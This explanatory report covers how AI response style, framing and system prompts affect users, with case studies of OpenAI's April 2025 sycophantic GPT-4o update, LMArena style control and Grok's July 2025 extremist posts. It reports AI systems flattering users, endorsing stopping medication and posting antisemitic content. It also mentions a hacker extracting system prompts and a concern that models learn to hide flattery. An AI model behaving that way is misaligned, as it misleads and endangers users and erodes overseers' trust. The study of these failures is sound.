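# How the tone, framing and pacing of AI responses affect people's decisions and wellbeing

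## What response style is, what sets it and how it is measured

Response style is how an AI system delivers an answer, including its tone, length, layout, friendliness and apparent certainty. A chatbot can give the same facts in many styles. Developers choose some aspects of style deliberately, while others are side effects of training. Researchers have begun to study whether style affects people's decisions and their wellbeing afterwards.

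In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot whether to start a tablet that lowers the risk of a heart attack. Of 100 people with his test results, 10 have a heart attack within ten years if they don't take the tablet, and 7 if they do. He might get any of these replies.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warm | "It makes sense that you want to think this over. Of 100 people with your results, 10 have a heart attack within ten years without the tablet, and 7 with it. I'm happy to go through it with you." |
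| Blunt | "Ten-year heart attack risk: 10 in 100 without the tablet, 7 in 100 with it." |
| Hedged | "It looks as though roughly 10 in 100 people with your results might have a heart attack within ten years without the tablet, and perhaps 7 in 100 with it." |
| Framed as a loss | "If 100 people like you turn the tablet down, 10 have a heart attack within ten years. Three of them would have avoided it by taking the tablet." |

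The content is the same in each reply. Without the tablet, 10 in 100 people have a heart attack within ten years, and with it, 7 in 100 do. The warm, blunt and hedged replies differ in response style. Warmth here means wording that leads a reader to infer friendliness and good intent. The loss version differs in framing, which means the true aspects it stresses and the terms used to describe them. In a gain version, the figures would be the 93 in 100 people who avoid a heart attack over the ten years with the tablet and the 90 in 100 who avoid one without it. A table can't show pacing, the timing of an exchange. The figures could arrive immediately or after ten seconds, in one message or over four, and the exchange could end with a follow-up question or a goodbye.

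These distinctions are not always sharp. The "perhaps" in "perhaps 7 in 100" is a matter of manner only as long as the man comes away with the right number. If the evidence is solid and the hedging persuades him that it is shaky, it has misled him about the evidence.

Agreement is the hardest case to classify as content or style. Suppose the man writes that he feels fine and will skip the tablet, and the chatbot replies that he knows his own body best. The reply is content because it endorses his reasoning, but it also sounds kind to him, and anyone sorting replies by tone would label it warm. The usual name for this fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the situation warrant.

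Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often warranted. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as a failure only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automated grader first labels the claim (valid, refuted, contested, a matter of faith and so on), then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Leaving out a relevant concern ranks as more agreeable than staying neutral, so a reply can score as sycophantic without any flattery.

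A feature of style is safety-relevant if it changes the chance or size of harm to users or to others. Many features, probably including a chatbot's frequent use of bullet points, are only pleasant or irritating. A soothing tone would be safety-relevant if it led people to skip a drug they need. It is harder to tell whether such harm comes from the manner of the reply, its content, or the way one alters the other.

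### Framing alone can move a choice

The best-known evidence that wording can change a decision comes from a study that did not involve AI. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option.

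A second group of 155 read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option and 78% chose the gamble. Support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower than in the first group.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. The words "saved" and "die" determine whether people see the outcomes as gains or losses. If *v* is the subjective value of an outcome, saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓v(600), so people prefer the sure option. For losses, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a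 two-thirds chance of 600, or v(−400) < ⅔v(−600), so people gamble. (The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with decision weights, which strengthens the preference for a sure gain.)

The effect has mostly held up, but at a smaller size. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a joint replication by 36 teams found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. In his own replication, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans about Covid rules in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found effects at least as large as the joint replication did, so his result looks like an exception, though it isn't clear why.

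One objection to treating framing as manner rather than content is that "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, so people may be responding to the missing half of the description. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* tested this with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between options that spelled out both halves. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but a framing effect remained without them. So some of the classic result comes from what the description omits, which is close to content, and some from the wording itself.

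### What sets the style of a reply

A chatbot acquires its style in stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to continue any passage. The resulting base model has no consistent style. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave successive versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, the openings of *New Yorker* stories and compared the continuations with the originals. The base model's style varied from story to story about six times as much as the human writers' did. About 47% of its sentences conveyed conflict, compared with 20% in the originals.

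Pretraining also produces habits that people often attribute to later training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies components of the model Llama-3.1-8B through which a stated opinion influences the answer. These components already exist in the base model, but the ten strongest have more than twice the effect in the finished chat model.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate example responses. This stage removes most of the variety in style. In the OLMo models, the spread of style fell from six times the human level to 0.84 of it, and two later stages of training reduced it to about half the human level. By the end, conflict had fallen to 7.5% of sentences, and emotionally neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in human writing. Li and colleagues studied only fiction.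 The base model also received its prompts in a different form from the others, which may explain part of the first drop.

Fine-tuning a model to use a particular tone doesn't take much data. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) used 100 examples to get a very small model to answer conversationally, and fine-tuning worked better than written instructions. Researchers also use fine-tuning in experiments on tone. To make the training data for *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), discussed below, they had a model rewrite replies to be warmer while keeping the facts.

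Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which scores each response and makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores are based on people's choices between pairs of replies or on the judgements of a second model, and both are biased towards certain styles. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers earlier evidence that human raters favour longer answers and answers that match their beliefs. The automated scorers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did.

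Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only modest support for the common view that chatbots flatter users because human raters reward it. They graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result in all three. When users made moral claims that were wrong, raters on the open voting site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a project that recruited across five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much raters reward agreeableness seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they think their task is.

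Their experiment with automated judges reveals more about the mechanism. The team asked a model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness scheme penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony scheme rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained with schemes that stressed a value, compared with 36.9% when the schemes stressed its opposite.

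Three points is a small effect, and the team had picked these 20 values because they looked likely to show one. Twenty values drawn at random had effects in both directions. Even so, a goal for tone changed the content of responses without anyone asking for it. OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, discussed in the next section, made the wider problem well known.

After training, developers can still steer a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation that users usually don't see. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In a few paragraphs of the 24 July 2026 version (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026), Anthropic tells the model to be warm but willing to push back, to keep replies brief with at most one question each, and to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". It also tells the model not to ask users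 to stay when they are ready to leave.

Tone instructions can change more than tone, and a developer can't tell from the wording of one how it will affect the answers. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), the same warmth prompt lowered accuracy in mathematics on GPT-4o mini and raised it on a Llama model. The long prompt probably helped the Llama model, the weaker of the two, by giving it some structure to reason with.

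Users can also adjust ChatGPT's style themselves. OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and layout in December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth down doesn't make a response shorter or less complete, but the company's sample replies don't fully match this claim. When a user asks for job interview tips, the warmer reply offers encouragement and suggests strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The cooler reply adds researching the company and checking the logistics.

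Something similar happens with ChatGPT's preset personalities, which OpenAI describes as guiding only how the system communicates. In one set of sample replies, a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. ChatGPT answers that they probably are in the Friendly, Professional and Candid styles, but in the Efficient style it answers that nobody can conclude anything without more data. These are a few illustrations rather than an experiment, but they show how easily a change in style can also change the substance of an answer.

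Memory can affect response style even when the user changes no settings. OpenAI notes that a saved memory can override a chosen personality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and compared 14 models with and without it. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made almost no difference. The user's own manner had a larger effect. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user signalled no wish to hear disagreement, and 14% when the user invited it.

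Memory can also change the wording of replies. In *OP-Bench* (2026), where the prompt asked the model to act as the user's friend, replies that drew on memory were more deferential and agreeable. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles.

The last layer is the interface, which controls much of the pacing. Older research on websites mostly found that delay annoys people, and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) treats a chatbot's delay as "a tunable design variable". *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) kept the model the same and varied the wait. Modest pauses could make the answers seem better, while long ones risked seeming inefficient. Trust stayed high even when the wait was 20 seconds.

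### How researchers measure style and its effects

The easiest way to measure style is to score the text. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tracked 24 features of style in 13 models and found that, on average, about 20 of the features differed from the baseline by more than 10%. All 13 models overused "However" at the start of sentences, by 332% on average.

Counts like these need a judgement about context before they mean much. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of eight developers' models as they stood on 1 October 2026, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern with only a weak tie to what the conversation needs. Their list covers pet words, stock openings, rhetorical templates, routine praise, canned empathy, repetition and padding. For any such pattern they propose two rates:

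- recurrence = responses that contain the pattern ÷ all responses
- unwarranted use = responses where a human judge finds at least one use of it out of place ÷ all responses

If a phrase of condolence appears in 300 of 1,000 replies, its recurrence is 30%. If 250 of those 300 replies went to people who had just described a death, and the judges object only to the other 50, its unwarranted use is 5%.

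Wu and colleagues found few numbers that allow a comparison of the newest models. In Anthropic's own audit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average comes from about 4,000 automated investigations, so it describes behaviour under Anthropic's tests, not the share of everyday chats that are sycophantic. Much of the other evidence is user testimony, and it is mixed. One user preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash for coding but went back to the older 3.1 Pro for advice, because Flash seemed to moralise. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Xiaomi did this on 25 September, so two people who tested the system a day apart may have tested different models.

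Text scores don't measure whether a response changed what anyone believed or did. They can also miss sycophancy, which Wu and colleagues distinguish from verbal tics. A model can flatter someone without using a pet phrase, or repeat one while rejecting a false claim.

Benchmark accuracy measures harm more directly than counting phrases does. Researchers set questions with known answers, vary the style and check whether the answers get worse. This can detect when style changes content, which counting phrases can't. The results depend heavily on the choice of test, though. Models trained to be warmer can keep their standard scores and still make more mistakes elsewhere. Wu and colleagues also describe two tests of whether models give in when a user pushes back, and the two rank the models differently. Benchmarks don't involve real users, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic users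 and prewritten messages, so their percentages measure how susceptible a model is, not how often actual users meet the problem.

User ratings can be swayed by things other than the quality of a reply. In the experiment on waiting times, people's judgements of quality changed when only the delay had changed. Ratings also capture how a reply feels at the time. Wu and colleagues observe of experiments on personal conflicts that a reply can increase people's satisfaction while making their later judgement worse. In those cases, a high rating may be a sign of harm.

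Observed decisions give stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assign people to different wordings and record what they choose, as Tversky and Kahneman did. To show that a wording caused harm, though, an experiment also needs a standard for the better choice. The disease problem has none, because neither programme is wrong. Its 50-point swing shows that wording influenced people, but not that anyone chose badly. As Gaines writes of the problem, "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." When there is a standard, researchers can separate reliance, which means acting on or deferring to an AI system's advice, from overreliance, which means doing so when the advice is wrong. Most such experiments are also brief and hypothetical, and people may take an imaginary epidemic less seriously than their own prescription.

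The best evidence on how response style affects wellbeing would come from studies that randomly assign people a chatbot style for several weeks and have them fill in validated wellbeing scales before, during and after. These scales are questionnaires on matters such as loneliness or low mood that earlier research has shown to measure what they are meant to. Such studies are slow and expensive. The people who fare worst may drop out, small average changes can hide large ones in a few individuals, and scales that ask users about themselves don't measure harm to anyone else. A developer may also update the model during the study. If a month with a warm chatbot does leave people lonelier, researchers can't tell whether the warmth or the different advice that came with it was the cause unless they varied the two separately.

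## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised almost anything users wrote. The company started withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI later explained how it had trained and tested the model. Based on that account, the flattery came at least partly from a choice about which responses to reward.

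### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday 25 April. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, according to its 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on X that Friday that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, in a post quoted in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

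Users spent the weekend sharing its replies. When one described a joke business selling "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A third posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication, according to BBC News, as cited in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

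People chose which of these screenshots to share, and some users were trying to get a bad reply, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT behaved this way. They do show that the problem went beyond a gushing tone. ChatGPT's approval of stopping the medication would have been just as dangerous in one flat sentence. Besides flattery, OpenAI's description of the fault includes validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, and a reply can fuel someone's anger without sounding warm.

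By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly because that requires no retraining. On Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to a post by Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

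OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but restoring it may not have solved much of the problem. That version had been released in late March and was known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that it was sycophantic too. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered it. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating.

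Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't tie these cases to the April update, which was live for only a few days. Case reports can't show how these people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot.

### How user approval outweighed the main signal

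OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

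Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. Each answer gets two scores from 0 to 1, one on the main signal and one for user approval.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

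With the first pair of weights, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and wins. With the second pair, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and loses. The answers are the same in both cases, and the candid one still scores higher on the main signal, but it loses the second time because approval counts for more.

The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than about 29% of the weight. Changes that look harmless one at a time can therefore alter the result when combined. If approval starts at 20% and one change raises it to 25%, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.675. A second change of the same size would also be harmless on its own, but together they raise approval to 30%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI's real changes were more varied, since new memory features and fresher data don't simply alter a weight.

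Training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the standard set-up, in which the developer maximises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If *d* is one answer's lead in score and *β* is the strength of the limit, ideal training multiplies that answer's starting odds by e^(d/β). Suppose the model starts out giving each answer half the time and *β* is 0.02. It would end up flattering the user about 5% of the time with the first pair of weights in the table and about 98% of the time with the second. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't include the actual weights, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real effect.

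The accounts mostly agree that user approval played a part in the update's sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the update similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The post-mortem is more cautious. It describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift and doesn't give results for the update without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to check. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

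It's also unclear how new the signal was. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs data as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in the post-mortem it described the reward signal based on that data as an addition in this update. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows these systems closely, wrote in a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem that he was surprised the company apparently hadn't used the data this way before (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

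User approval still has some value as a signal because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The problem is mostly that users rate advice before they see its results. The man with the joke business can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading that he is a genius, but he might not find out for a year that he has lost $30,000. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually learn how the advice turned out, though often they never do.

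### Why the tests passed

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations mainly covered malicious users, as well as high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. The release process included no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid sycophancy in its Model Spec. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

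A standard sycophancy test might not have caught everything either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user signals in the prompt. That definition suits automated tests whose questions have right answers. It fits less well when someone asks for an opinion on a cereal cafe, or is furious with a relative and wants encouragement.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies of the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied on much the same kind of evidence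 as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval should do well on them.

Before launch, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new version in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

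On either account, OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over testers' subjective complaint about how the model felt. It has since called this "the wrong call". The testers' unease about tone turned out to be a sign of a problem with content, which a company is likely to miss if it regards tone as cosmetic.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It committed to treating problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is people's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. (A later section covers the tests and rules that followed.)

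Even with these changes, OpenAI still has a commercial reason to prefer a model that people come back to. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The system prompt before and after

OpenAI didn't publish either system prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets them side by side. In the earlier prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI also asked for natural conversation and "genuine curiosity".

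The replacement dropped these lines but kept the request for warmth. OpenAI now told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly", to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and to be direct and professional.

People understandably blamed the line about the user's vibe. If a user is wildly excited about a bad plan, a reply that matches the excitement is hard to distinguish from approval of the plan, even though tone matching (adapting a reply to how the user writes) seems polite. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, seemed to support this explanation when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an "antidote".

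Later evidence suggests that the prompt wasn't the main cause. Willison updated his post to say that OpenAI had since confirmed that the vibe line wasn't to blame, and that other observers believed it had been in the prompt for much longer. He doesn't link to the confirmation, but the post-mortem is consistent with it. There, OpenAI attributes the problem to training and discusses the system prompt only as a quick way to reduce the damage.

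It is therefore unclear how much the prompt contributed. A line that did little harm with one model could do more with a model that had learned to produce answers users approve of. OpenAI could test this by running the old and updated models with each of the two prompts and comparing the results. If flattery rose sharply only when the updated model had the old prompt, both the update and the prompt would have contributed. The post-mortem includes neither this comparison nor a figure for the effect of the emergency fix, which OpenAI credits with reducing "much of the negative impact".

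Several people close to the field doubted that a system prompt alone could fully correct the flattery. Shortly after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to control something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), argued that developers can't simply switch off sycophancy once they have trained it into a model.

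Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warns in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Subtler flattery would be a worse problem, since users caught the April update within two days largely because its flattery was so crude.

System prompts alone can still do a good deal of harm, as they did in July 2025 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

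### How style sways votes on LMArena

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's thumbs-up data to measure how much style affects approval in general, because the data is private. Public evidence comes from the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). A visitor types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks the models based on these votes.

It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each AI model has a strength, written *β*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

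P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. The method estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes. Developers often use closely related mathematics to turn people's choices between replies into reward signals, so people's preference for a certain style can affect training the same way it affects a leaderboard.

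In the plain version, a model that wins because its answers are long looks exactly like one that wins because they are right. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then running the site, dealt with this by adding terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each *z* is the difference between the two replies on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each coefficient *γ* measures how strongly that feature sways votes. With these terms included, *β* is closer to what a model's strength would be if its replies had the same length and layout as its rival's.

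For length, *z* starts as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B). A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore matters much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens, where the ratio is 0.33, than between replies of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. LMSYS then normalised every feature so that the coefficients were comparable.

In April 2025, the month of the ChatGPT update, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. An AI model sorted replies by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

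| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Coefficient, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

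Length had a far larger effect than anything else in the table. Between two equally strong models, a reply one normalised unit longer would win about 56% of the time. Emoji made almost no difference on average.

Tone had a clear but smaller effect. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates exaggerate the role of tone, because cheerful replies may also be longer or come from better models. The coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042 when LMArena did not control for length and layout, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm is probably a preference for long, well-formatted answers.

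Oddly, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. A fuller copy of the study, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, suggests that this reflects users who ask the chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result. A harsh tone shouldn't count as a fault in those cases, because the user requested it.

Controlling for style can change the rankings considerably. In the 2024 analysis, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives more recent figures from a different site, where people compare replies in the middle of their own conversations. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time there moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of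 the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

Scale AI also found that people preferred replies that took longer to load. It suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thinking. This would fit the previous section's experiment on waiting times, where modest pauses could make answers seem better.

Style control is now a routine part of the rankings. Arena's release of historical data includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records corrections added in May 2026 for two biases found in a new source of votes, one towards the reply on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. For search models, though, Arena made the ranking without style control the default in August 2025, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

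The corrections matter more when the leading models have similar scores. In September 2026, Arena's list of the best text models at each price had Claude Fable 5 on 1506 points, Claude Opus 4.6 on 1505 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 on 1500. On the Elo scale used for such rankings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and one normalised unit of extra length added about 41 points in April 2025. If length still has anything like that effect, it could easily reorder models six points apart.

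The main objection to style control is that it relies on observational data. Nobody assigned reply lengths at random, and a longer reply may be better because it explains its reasoning. In that case, controlling for length discounts some real quality along with the padding. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024 and hoped to run randomised trials.

The tone results also don't prove that people reward flattery itself. LMArena told the AI model that sorted the replies to ignore the users' messages and judge only the chatbot's tone, so a reply labeled "very positive" could contain undeserved praise or just be cheerful.

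Averages may also hide a lot of disagreement. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper based on the site's data, finds that people's tastes differ mainly over features such as readability, length, tone and formatting. After the rollback, OpenAI similarly observed that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and it promised them more choice. Letting people choose a tone makes sense if the differences are matters of taste, but it doesn't help someone whose preferred chatbot responds approvingly to a dangerous decision.

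Style control has the same limitation. A GPT-4o version dated 26 March 2025, apparently the one that OpenAI restored, came fifth in an example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which used votes released that July and did not adjust for style. Adding terms for length and tone could remove whatever advantage the model gained from long or cheerful replies. But those terms couldn't show whether a reply was wrong to call a business plan genius, because that depends on the plan.

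## Tone instructions in Grok's system prompt, July 2025

When the chatbot Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed three lines of instructions, mostly about tone, and said that the model itself was not at fault. OpenAI, by contrast, had blamed training for ChatGPT's flattery and changed the system prompt as a quick fix.

### What Grok posted and how xAI explained it

Grok replies publicly to users who tag it in posts on the social network X, which Elon Musk also owns. On 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler to deal with them and embraced the name "MechaHitler" (Czopek 2025, PolitiFact). It also wrote graphic descriptions of sexual violence against a civil rights researcher after several users asked for them (Morrow and Eadicicco, *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*).

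xAI apologised on 12 July. In its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company traced the problem to a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage reproduced in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*.

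If that account is right, the incident was close to a natural experiment, because the same model behaved very differently during the 16 hours it ran with different instructions.

### How three lines about manner could change content

The first line xAI blamed was an instruction to tell it like it is and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Bluntness alone is a matter of style, but this line also names a group Grok may offend, which suggests a political position. A model trained on online text could imitate the people who usually talk that way, including their opinions.

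In the second line, xAI told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. This resembles the line in ChatGPT's April 2025 prompt about matching the user's vibe, but it goes further because a post's context includes what people in the thread have claimed. According to xAI, Grok's instruction made it put consistency with earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing.

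The third line was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", followed by an instruction not to repeat information already in the post. xAI found that Grok would sometimes set aside its core values to be engaging. The instruction against repetition may have made this worse, although xAI doesn't discuss it. A chatbot that is agreeing with a hostile post and can't repeat it has to say something new, and the easiest thing to add is another accusation.

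Suppose a user angrily posts that every landlord in town is a crook and asks Grok to comment. Grok would reply angrily because it is told to reflect the post's tone. It would leave out that most landlords obey the law because it is told not to be afraid to offend. To be engaging without repeating the post, it would add a new example of a crooked landlord, whether or not the example was true. None of the three instructions mentions landlords, but following them would make the reply broader and less accurate than a neutral one.

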